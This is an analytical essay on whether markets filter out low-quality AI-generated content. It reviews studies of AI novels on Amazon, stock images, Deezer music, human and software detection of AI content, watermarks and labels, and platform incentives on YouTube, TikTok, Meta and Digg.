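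Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, may make AI novels more competitive. Members can borrow another book without paying extra, so they lose only time if one disappoints them. In genres where more titles are available through the service, human novels' lead over AI novels was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue. But the sales data do not separate borrowing from buying. The comparison also drew on only eight genres and left out the middle ones, so other differences between genres could easily explain the result.

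### Why readers can gain while authors lose

The two book studies seem to disagree about how common AI books are because they count different things. Reimers and Waldfogel include every kind of e-book, including many that hardly anyone buys and travel and computing guides, which have particularly high AI shares. Chakrabarty and colleagues cover only fiction, exclude titles that never rose above about 1.5 millionth place in Amazon's sales ranking, and require more AI text before they count a book as AI. AI books can therefore make up a majority of a market's new releases but a much smaller share of the books people buy.

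The two studies also measure effects on different people. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate what readers gain and how much established authors publish, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measure what each book earns. Suppose an author goes from publishing three novels a year that earn $2,000 each to four that earn $1,400 each. Output rises by a third and readers have an extra book to choose from, but the author's income falls from $6,000 to $5,600.

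Reimers and Waldfogel find that the number of ratings per human book held roughly steady, but Chakrabarty and colleagues find that revenue per human novel fell. This difference is harder to resolve. Lower prices could explain it, since a reader who pays less may still leave a rating. The choice of books could also explain it, because self-published romance and crime novels probably compete more directly with AI than human-written books as a whole do.

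### Stock images

Shoppers on Amazon usually don't know which books contain AI, but buyers of stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, often know which images are AI-made. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock-image marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images if their makers labelled them. Buyers could filter their searches by whether an image was AI-made, and every image cost the same, so AI images could not win sales by being cheaper.

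The marketplace continued to ban AI from branded images, such as pictures of Starbucks or Tesla products, mainly because of copyright concerns. This gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market, of which 395 were branded, and collected about 3.3 million images. Their method, called difference-in-differences, is

effect of AI = change in markets open to AI − change in markets closed to AI.

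If sales rose 50% in the open markets and 10% in the closed ones, the estimated effect of AI would be 40 percentage points. Anything that affected the whole site equally, such as a redesign or a recession, would cancel out.

The most recent estimates come from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*:

| Outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | +136% | −15% |
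| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers who could see the label bought large numbers of AI images and bought fewer human-made ones. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that people reject AI work whenever they know what it is. It does not show that they accept low-quality AI content, because the marketplace's staff review every submission and turn away redundant or technically poor work. The buyer is also seldom the final audience, and a reader who dislikes the AI picture above a news article has no say in the purchase.

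Goldberg and Lam also conclude that quality rose. They trained a model on images from before the policy to predict from an image's visual features whether it would sell, and used that prediction as their measure of quality. In Goldberg's later estimates, this measure rose 10% overall and 2% among human-made images, probably because weaker artists left. However, the measure reflects only what sold before AI images arrived, and it is fairly rough. Given one image that sold and one that did not, the model would score the one that sold higher about 72% of the time.

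The findings on variety have become less favourable to AI. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam found that AI images added variety to the market, and that many were unlike anything offered before. Goldberg's 2026 abstract reports that AI images are "heavily concentrated", which may limit their value, while human artists have moved into niches. Both findings can be true if AI producers introduced new kinds of images and then made many similar ones of each kind.

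The comparison group is imperfect. The two markets had followed similar trends before the policy, but 82% of new branded images sold, compared with 24% of the others. Some of the crowding out also began in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, when human artists cut production. This suggests that some of them left in protest or because they expected to lose sales.

Legal requirements may have protected some human work. A picture of a person needs a signed release from the person shown, which is harder to provide when that person is AI-generated. In markets made up mainly of pictures of people, human production fell by about 17%, compared with 23% elsewhere, according to the 2025 estimates.

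*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, also reduced their uploads, and that those who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, reduced them more than others did. Loyalty may explain the contrast with Amazon. Readers often follow an author from book to book, while someone who needs a picture of a traffic jam probably doesn't care who made it.

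### Music on Deezer

Rejection of AI appears to be strongest in music. Deezer, a French streaming service that runs its own detector, was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. The later figures below all come from Deezer and appear in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and, for June 2026, PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

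| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Share of AI streams judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% (during 2025) |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | More than half on the busiest days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (during 2025) |

A fraudulent stream is a fake play, usually by software, meant to collect royalties. In 2025, 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent. If AI tracks account for 2% of all streams and 85% of those streams are fake, genuine listening to AI music is 0.3% of the total.

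That figure overstates how far listeners have rejected AI music, for two reasons. First, Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners have less chance to choose them. Deezer has excluded more than 42 million tracks since it launched its detector, according to a company announcement from October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Second, the share of uploads counts only new tracks, while the share of streams covers decades of recorded music. New songs by unknown human bands face the same competition from older music. AI's share of the plays of newly uploaded tracks would be a fairer comparison.

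Fraud also undermines the market argument, which relies on profit depending on demand. A producer who can fake plays can earn royalties without attracting listeners. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from royalty payments, and PCWPlus reported in July 2026 that Deezer would also delete AI tracks that producers had promoted with fake plays and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months.

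### What people say and what they choose

In surveys, people are wary of AI music. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% wanted labels on all AI music, including human work made with AI assistance, and 69% thought that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Among streaming users, 60% wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts. These answers concern fairness and disclosure more than enjoyment, and someone who worries about musicians' incomes may still like an AI song. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, because it presents itself as the service that labels AI music.

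The same survey found that 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's data show that 57% of people have some. If the two figures described the same group, at least 31% of users would have AI music without realising it (74 + 57 − 100). They may not describe the same group, and one AI track in a playlist of 500 is enough to count. Still, many people who say they object to AI music are evidently not avoiding it, probably in part because they can't tell which music is AI-generated.

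The survey therefore cannot show whether listeners would drop these songs if they knew. Deezer may soon have better evidence, because it plans to add a setting by the end of 2026 that lets users exclude AI music from their searches. The number of people who turn it on will show how many care enough to avoid AI music.

Reimers and Waldfogel's January version quotes a Goodreads user who compiled a list of suspected AI books and wrote that "of course no one would buy them if they knew". Publishers sometimes act as if this were true. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. But publishers also have reputations to protect, and buyers of stock images knew that the images were AI-generated and bought them anyway. People may care more about who made a novel or a love song than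 about who made a stock image. If so, labels would reduce demand in some markets and barely affect it in others.

### Low sales and high volume

Low sales per item show that buyers usually choose something else, which supports a weak form of the first premise. They do not prove that buyers dislike AI content, because low sales are normal. About 41% of the books in Reimers and Waldfogel's main sample had no sales rank in April 2026, meaning no recent sales, and half of that sample came out before 2023, when almost no books contained AI.

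Low sales do not make AI books unprofitable either. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is at most 250 copies per book, which would disappoint most novelists. A writer who publishes two novels a year and sells 5,000 copies of each does 20 times as well per book, but sells only 10,000 copies in total. The producer's profit is

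profit = number of books × (copies per book × earnings per copy − cost per book).

If each copy earns $2 and each book costs $50 to produce, a business that sells 250 copies each of 200 books makes a profit of $90,000. Each book breaks even at 25 copies. Readers could buy 80% fewer copies and the business would still make $10,000. The upload limit Amazon introduced in 2023 was three books a day per author, which allows more than 1,000 a year.

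Many producers seem to give up. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors after their first substantially AI-generated novel, and only 385 released another during the following year. Some of the rest may have switched pen names or published books that the sample missed. But Amazon's monthly releases kept rising through 2025, so newcomers more than replaced anyone who left. Among the 385 who continued, 287 published more books per month than before.

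## Whether people and software can tell AI content apart

A market can filter slop only if someone can identify it. That requires spotting that AI made something and judging that it is poor, two tasks that people often confuse. A perfect AI detector would flag a careful essay that its author polished with a chatbot, even though the essay is not slop. Researchers quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, say that software can detect AI's involvement in a text but can't prove how the writer used it.

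Buyers can sometimes manage without knowing whether a person or AI made something, as Amazon's customers did with unlabelled AI books. Origin matters more when quality is hard to check, as with a travel guide that merely looks accurate, or when people value human authorship for its own sake. Polished writing doesn't reliably indicate quality or human authorship. In several of the studies that Ramos (2026) reviews in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, evaluators thought AI-written application statements and manuscripts were better than human ones.

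### How well people recognise AI content

Ramos covers 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance, and accuracy ranged from 28% to 67%. Text was hardest, with only 2 of 24 estimates clearly above 50%. This count somewhat understates people's ability, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, and many studies had only a handful. For example, two admissions raters who identified AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time did not count as clearly better than chance.

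How well people recognise AI images depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used difficult cases made with the image generator Midjourney, and 165 people got 54% right. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, but recognition of individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. The best result comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), in which 1,664 people averaged 85%. They practised on four portraits first, and two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, which may have helped anyone inclined to answer "AI".

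Video is harder to classify. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, almost exactly the score they had predicted on average, although they overrated themselves relative to other people. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested 87 viewers and found 60% accuracy overall, but only 43% for clips Veo 3 made from text prompts alone. Viewers also mistook real footage of natural scenery for AI about half the time.

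Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played 308 listeners pairs of songs in which one was by a human and the other had been made by a user of the AI service Suno. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners who picked one of the two as AI were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs sounded alike, the figure rose to 66%, perhaps because differences in style no longer distracted listeners.

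In a survey by Deezer and Ipsos, participants heard two AI clips and one human clip, and 97% could not tell which was which, according to CBS News' *People can't tell AI-generated music from real thing anymore, survey shows*. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, a coin toss for each clip would have produced a 12.5% pass rate. The actual rate of 3% therefore suggests that listeners shared a mistaken idea of what AI music sounds like.

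All of these experiments asked people to look for AI, which few people do while scrolling. In one small study in Ramos's review, participants who knew that their chat partner might be a machine identified it 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned.

### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

Jiawei Zhang's version of the market argument needs only some users to notice a fall in quality, and reviews let those users warn everyone else. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (September 2026), Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Software classified 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as voicing a suspicion that AI had written the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and under 6% in each of the seven other categories, the highest of which was gardening.

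Some reviewers had good evidence, such as photographs of the wrong plants or an author who did not seem to exist. Others only asserted that AI was responsible, and two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general complaint about formulaic writing. A shopper who reads one such review can't tell whether it is about the book's origin or its quality. The accusation is much more credible when several reviewers independently cite concrete evidence, as Dibia found for four books.

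Accusations of AI authorship had no visible effect on sales. Accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, against 7 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most accused title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, kept an average of 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews in the sample alleged AI authorship. But every book in the study was a bestseller, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller lists.

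Some of these reviewers may be good judges. Dibia cites research in which people who used AI daily for their own writing recognised AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. But shoppers can't easily tell the good judges from the reviewers who are guessing.

### How text detectors work

Software now recognises AI text much better than most people do. Developers train a detector on examples of human and AI writing until it picks up differences in wording and structure. Pangram, for instance, trained its detector on human text from before 2021, according to Straight Arrow News' *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags*. The detector gives each new text a score, and its user treats anything above a chosen threshold as AI. A higher threshold flags less human writing by mistake but misses more AI text. Raschka, an AI researcher, built a similar tool that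 also scores a text in chunks to highlight suspicious passages.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés. They had four AI models write a matching version of each. With the threshold halfway up the scale, the error rates were:

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, depending on the model |
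|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free, open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 1,992 human-written texts, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 in 660. Short texts are harder, and Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words. The test used AI models from mid-2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular audits. Detectors have improved since 2023. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* cites a study from that year that found 14 tools neither accurate nor reliable.

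Rewriting can defeat a detector because it changes the wording the detector relies on. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to look human. The detector GPTZero then missed about half or more of the texts in most categories, while Pangram, another detector, still caught nearly all the longer passages. A person who thoroughly rewrites an AI draft may also hide its origin, but adds some of the care that slop lacks. Automatic rewriting adds no care, and a bulk producer can apply it to every text.

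Detectors also make mistakes on text that mixes human and AI writing. A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen scanned a report with Pangram, which correctly put the AI share at 9% but flagged the wrong passages. In an informal test described in *Does AI Detection Make Things Better When It's This Flawed?*, outrageoverload found that adding one AI paragraph to the end of an article changed the result from entirely human to entirely AI.

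Detectors for AI music face similar problems. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) assembled 361,166 tracks to test 11 detectors in *MUSEBENCH*. They note that earlier research found detectors were often strong on familiar kinds of material but weaker on unfamiliar ones. A streaming service that relied on such a detector could miss songs from a new AI tool or penalise musicians whose style its developers had not included.

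### What a flag means

Even a good detector produces many false accusations when most of what it scans is human. Suppose a platform scans 1,000 posts, of which 10% are AI-made, with a detector that catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It flags 95 of the 100 AI posts and 18 of the 900 human ones, so 18 of the 113 flags, or 16%, are wrong. In general,

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − a)f ÷ [(1 − a)f + ad],

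where a is the share of posts that are AI-made, f is the false positive rate and d is the share of AI posts that the detector catches. If only 1% of posts were AI-made, the same detector would be wrong about two-thirds of the posts it flagged.

The detector is even less accurate as a filter for slop. If 40 of the 100 AI posts are careful work, it flags 38 of them. It also wrongly flags 18 human posts, so 56 of its 113 flags, about half, are on posts that are not slop. Better technology can remove those 18 false positives, but even a perfect AI detector would flag all 40 careful posts.

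### Complaints about Substack's detector

The newsletter platform Substack faced both problems in 2026, when it gave readers a button that scans posts and comments with Pangram. Substack's business depends on readers paying for individual writers. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* describes the feature as a bet that proof of a human author has value.

Writers objected to the tool almost at once. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, the ghostwriter Alice Lemee argues that a single false accusation can do almost irreversible damage to a writer's reputation. Mack Collier, another Substack writer who objects, uses AI openly and maintains that it improves the posts, so a flag would be correct, but readers might take it as a judgment of their quality. Tsu reports in *Sick of AI slop?* that other writers complained that the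 tool had mistaken human posts for AI.

How often detectors mistake human writing for AI is in dispute. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that its false positive rate is about 1 in 10,000, while latetothefuture, in *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken*, puts detectors' error rate at almost 1 in 70. For every million human-written posts scanned, the first rate would produce 100 false accusations and the second about 14,000. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes on Substack, fears that writers who are not native English speakers will suffer most. Illingworth's post on theslowai, *Substack’s AI Detector and the Return of the Witch Hunt*, cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of such writers' essays as AI-generated. Those detectors are now old, so the figure may not apply to Pangram.

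Substack limited the damage its AI-detection tool could do. The tool scans only texts of more than 100 words and shows the result only to readers who ask for it, according to the announcement quoted in Racket News' *On Substack's New AI-Spotting Tool*. A scan does not affect which posts Substack recommends, and writers can report mistakes or turn scanning off. But turning it off may look like an admission of using AI, and writers who dispute a score have little to offer except drafts and their reputation.

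### Watermarks and provenance data

Detectors infer a file's origin from its content, while provenance data and watermarks record the origin when the file is made. Under C2PA, the main industry standard for provenance data, a camera or AI tool attaches a record of what made the file, when it was made, and how it was later edited. A digital signature lets software check that nobody has tampered with the record. A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, like SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's Veo 3 embeds in its videos.

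For this information to reach a viewer, the toolmaker must add it, editing programs must preserve it, the platform must display it, and the viewer must look. EU law now requires most AI providers to take the first step. If each step happens 80% of the time, the information reaches the viewer only 41% of the time. A screenshot is a new file without the original's record, and platforms often strip attached data when they process an upload. Invisible watermarks survive copying better, but people who run an AI model on their own computer can often leave them out. Visible watermarks are easy to remove. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) cropped them out of videos made with Google's Veo 3.1.

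A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a person made something, and people can't judge quality from an intact one. These systems are more useful to people who want to prove that their work is genuine, because they have a reason to keep the record that slop producers want to remove. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar point in late 2025 when he predicted that tracing real media would soon be more practical than tracing fakes. Honest photographers and musicians would then have to prove that their work is real.

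### What labels do to trust, liking and sharing

Even if a platform identifies AI content and labels it, the effect on demand may be small. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, had 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California. Some saw the original agency photograph and others a nearly identical AI image, with or without a label stating the source. The researchers then offered everyone the outlet's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group accepted, and neither the AI image nor the label made a clear difference.

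Most readers could not tell whether the picture they saw was real or AI-generated. About 47% thought that the real photograph was AI-generated, and 43% still thought so when it carried the agency's credit. People who believed that they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that suspicion hurts honest outlets. That is plausible, but they randomized only which picture readers saw, and readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

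Listeners also tend to prefer music they believe a human made. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 79% of listeners who confused the AI and human pieces in a calm pair preferred the AI one, compared with 14% of those who identified them correctly. Listeners took small flaws as signs of a human performer.

Creators who disclose their use of AI can lose trust too. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure lowered trust, whether or not people had already suspected AI. Rivals who stay silent avoid this loss of trust, so voluntary labeling gives careless producers a reason not to disclose unless someone checks.

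Partial labelling could also mislead people into assuming that everything without a label is human work. Adena and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because each participant saw only one picture. Such mistakes may affect what people share, since Xue and colleagues found that people who were too sure of their judgments were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them.

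General warnings can make people doubt true stories as well as false ones. In *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of 897 Canadian adults, explainer videos about generative AI made people more likely to call news false but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

### Paying for sources people already know

If people can't judge each item, they can rely on a publisher they trust, as Gans suggests. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026) with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers were randomly assigned one of two short picture quizzes. One asked which pictures were AI-generated, and the other asked which countries the pictures were taken in. Readers got only 28% of the AI questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing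 among four possible answers.

The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It also slightly reduced their trust in every news source on the list, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by about 0.05 standard deviations overall. Campante and colleagues had estimated this drop at 0.1 in a 2025 version of the paper.

Yet these readers used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 whose behaviour the researchers could track, daily visits rose by 2.5% over the first three days, but the increase soon faded. After five months, about 3% of subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the others. Campante and colleagues explain that a source can become more valuable even as people trust it less, if their trust in the alternatives falls further.

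This is some of the best evidence that the market can reward reliability, but 94% of the participants were already subscribers. The quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay for news, and visits rose among heavy readers but not light ones. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on worry or trust. The small loss of trust in other outlets is also a harm to others that a successful newspaper has no reason to consider. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, have registered a larger trial that randomly splits about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One group gets access to an article with advice on spotting deepfake videos, and another gets no email.

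Creators without an established name need another way to show that a person did the work. One option is a guarantee that the work is human-made. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, licenses a "Human Authored" mark for books, but relies mainly on the author's word. Substack lets writers add a "How I make this" statement. They also write this themselves, but readers there can compare it with a scan, which is subject to all the errors described above.

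If nobody checks a guarantee, a slop producer can use it as easily as a careful author can. Suppose a false claim earns a producer an extra $100 per book, and checks catch one false claim in 20. Lying pays unless getting caught costs more than $1,900. A novelist who has spent years building a readership under one name could easily lose that much, but a producer with 20 pen names can abandon one and keep publishing under the others.

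## Whether platforms funded by advertising gain by removing it

A platform can recognise slop more easily than its users can, because it sees how often an account uploads and which accounts seem to be linked. The third premise of the market argument is that platforms will act on this information because slop drives away users or advertisers. But slop also attracts views that platforms can sell to advertisers, and several of the largest platforms offer tools for making it.

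### What slop earns on YouTube

The best-known estimates come from Kapwing, which sells an online video editor with AI features. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing reviewed the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country in October 2025 and identified the ones that posted slop. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that 278 of the roughly 15,000 channels reviewed posted only AI video. Together, those 278 had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and might have been earning about $117 million a year.

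The most viewed channel was India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations. Kapwing estimates that its 2.07 billion views were worth $4.25 million a year, or at most $8,500 for each of its 500-odd videos. Kapwing calculated this from view counts, not the channel's accounts, using the midpoint of the range given by the statistics site Social Blade, which works out at about $2 per 1,000 views. At $1, the rate that Weedon and colleagues cite for Pakistan, the channel would earn about half as much. It may now earn nothing from advertising, since Tsu reports that YouTube has suspended it from a revenue-sharing programme.

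Even if the estimates are right, removing these channels, the most conspicuous slop, would cost YouTube very little. If it kept as much as it paid out, its share would be $117 million, and it sells tens of billions of dollars of advertising a year. Removing slop from the ordinary feed could cost much more, depending on how much of the feed is slop.

### What new users see

Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It counted 104 as AI-generated (21%) and 165 as "brainrot" (33%), its term for compulsive nonsense, often made with AI. In May 2026 it repeated the exercise on TikTok for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and classed 294 of the first 500 videos as slop (59%).

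Each figure comes from a single account. TikTok adjusts its feed to what a viewer does, so pausing over one early AI video could bring many more. Even if the 500 videos were independent, chance alone could shift the TikTok result by about four percentage points either way. Kapwing concludes that TikTok serves nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but it tested the two platforms seven months apart.

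Kapwing also uses its categories inconsistently. The YouTube report describes the 104 videos as AI-generated, but the TikTok report calls the same videos "AI brainrot". The TikTok count includes anything with obviously AI-made visuals, even if it was made with care. Kapwing also gains publicity from a striking number, although a company that sells AI video tools might equally prefer a small one.

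A platform presumably wants to keep new users, so what it shows them is still informative. TikTok says it starts new users on popular videos suited to a broad audience. The slop may have reached new users because it holds attention, or because so many people upload it that some gets through anyway. Kapwing says it cannot tell which explanation applies to YouTube.

Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos featured on TikTok's pages for popular tags. Slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category and about a third in science, health and history, but under 2% in fitness, music and fashion. Of 100 videos tagged #cartoonkids, 97 were slop. The figures cover what TikTok features rather than what people watch. Still, the pattern is a problem for the market argument, because young children are unlikely to complain about a badly made video or switch to a competitor.

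### Platforms that make their own AI video

Many platforms now help their users make AI content. More than a million channels used YouTube's AI tools in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026), which summarises a BBC article. The following month, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a top priority for the year but promised to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026).

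Snapchat's restriction on AI-generated videos suits its own products. In July 2026, it stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. But the restriction does not cover videos that users edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

Meta has gone further. An executive there said the company expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms in the same way as human ones, as Li and Banks note. In late 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI video. Many people mocked it as a showcase for slop, but in July 2026 Meta released the image generator Muse Image and previewed a video version. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the two would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its platforms. Meta withdrew the feature that altered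 other people's Instagram pictures, but kept the generator.

*Measured from the feed* (2026) recorded 3.3 million public videos on the feed of Sora, OpenAI's AI video service, over 54 days between February and April 2026, or about 61,000 a day. OpenAI discontinued the Sora app and website shortly afterwards. The closure does not prove that viewers rejected AI video, because generating video is expensive and a service can have many users and still lose money.

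It also had little effect on supply. Sora's feed was growing by about 22 million videos a year, while six other providers reported a combined total of about 6.2 billion. Grok Imagine, which belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X, accounted for 3.8 billion of those. Many of these videos never reach a public feed, but a platform that wanted to fill one cheaply would have plenty of material.

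Some producers no longer need a video generator. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a method that spread in autumn 2026, in which a language model writes a program that draws each frame. The paper's team used to need five days to make a five-minute animated science video and can now make three to five in a day, even with a team member checking each one. Videos made this way would lack the invisible watermarks that video generators add. The method works equally well for careful and careless producers, so a platform cannot treat its use as a sign of slop.

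### Complaints and departures

Paul Shovlin, an AI specialist at Ohio University, told Tsu that many platforms saw engagement rise because of slop, until there was so much of it that users struggled to find anything good. If so, slop benefits a platform only up to a certain point, and the platform may not notice that point until it has passed.

Users complain about AI-generated posts, and Kapwing cites a BBC journalist's observation that comments attacking such a post often get far more likes than the post itself. On an ad-funded service, however, those comments and likes also count as activity, and the people who write the comments have not left it.

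A platform could measure departures by showing less slop to a random group of users and comparing how long they stay with how long other users do. Platforms already run similar experiments. TikTok tested a child-safety feature to see how much it would reduce engagement, according to Louderback's *YOUTUBE KILLS THE VIRAL MONEY MACHINE*, an August 2026 issue of a newsletter on the creator business. But the figures that platforms have published about their clean-ups cover removals, clicks and views of slop, not how many users stayed or left.

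Removing slop can pay even if it keeps only a small share of the audience from leaving. Suppose slop brought in 59% of a feed's revenue, to match Kapwing's TikTok result, and the videos that replaced it would earn 90% as much. By the break-even rule given earlier, removal would pay, before the cost of filtering, if it kept about 6% of the audience from leaving.

Sign-ups at rivals that let users avoid AI content give a rough idea of how many people care enough to try an alternative. AFP's *Online platforms offer filtering to fight AI slop* (2026) reports that Cara, a social network for artists that filters out AI images, had more than a million users in January 2026. Coda Music, which lets listeners block AI songs from suggested playlists, had about 2,500. Both are tiny compared with Instagram and Spotify, and people can join Cara without giving up Instagram.

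Evidence that advertisers object to slop is mostly indirect. *Advertising as governance* (Joseph and Bishop, 2024) uses YouTube as a case study to argue that platforms' dependence on advertising is itself a form of governance. Kapwing writes that YouTube worries about advertisers feeling devalued by slop. Some brands, such as the gym chain Equinox, have run campaigns that play on people's irritation with it. But an advertiser can mock slop and still buy space beside it, and some advertisers make it themselves. An opinion piece from Barrett Media complains that YouTube is full of advertisements with synthetic narration and generic visuals, which bring the platform revenue. A large advertiser cutting its spending over slop would be much stronger evidence.

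### Digg's shutdown

Digg is the clearest case of junk hurting a platform. The link-sharing site relaunched as a test version, then shut down its app and laid off staff in March 2026, and it now collects AI news. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed automated accounts. Spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so posting there could lift their own sites in search results. According to a company statement quoted by Rogelberg, the bots arrived within hours of the launch, and Digg had not appreciated their "scale, sophistication, or speed".

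Digg had a strong incentive to remove the junk but could not do it. It also could not cut off the spammers' income, because the reward came from Google's rankings. This is a problem for the idea that cleaner rivals will push the large platforms to improve, since a new rival has fewer staff and less data to keep its own site clean. However, the explanation is Digg's own, and it concerns bots more than the quality of AI content. Digg was also a struggling start-up and may have had other troubles.

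### YouTube's removals

YouTube's most publicised removals followed a list by another company, Kapwing, which ranked the 100 most-subscribed slop channels in November 2025. By late January 2026, 16 of those channels had disappeared or lost their videos. Together they had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube deletes 4.7 billion views worth of AI spam videos* (2026).

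A YouTube spokesperson told The Verge that the company had removed 11 of the 16 channels Kapwing flagged, for breaking its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, and had suspended one from revenue sharing. According to a repost of that article, *Youtube top ai channels removed kapwing* (2026), the owners had renamed, hidden or deleted the rest, although news reports credited YouTube with removing all 16. YouTube did not remove these channels for poor quality as such. The 16 channels' 4.7 billion views were only about 7% of the 63 billion that Kapwing found on all-AI channels.

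Slop was still easy to find afterwards:

- In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified 26 connected channels in English and Russian. Eight had stopped posting at the same time and later restarted together.
- In May, the trade publication Tubefilter (2026) wrote that such channels were appearing faster than YouTube could deal with them. More than 200 experts had signed a letter asking Mohan to keep slop out of children's recommendations.
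- In August, Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, described channels that drew huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states.

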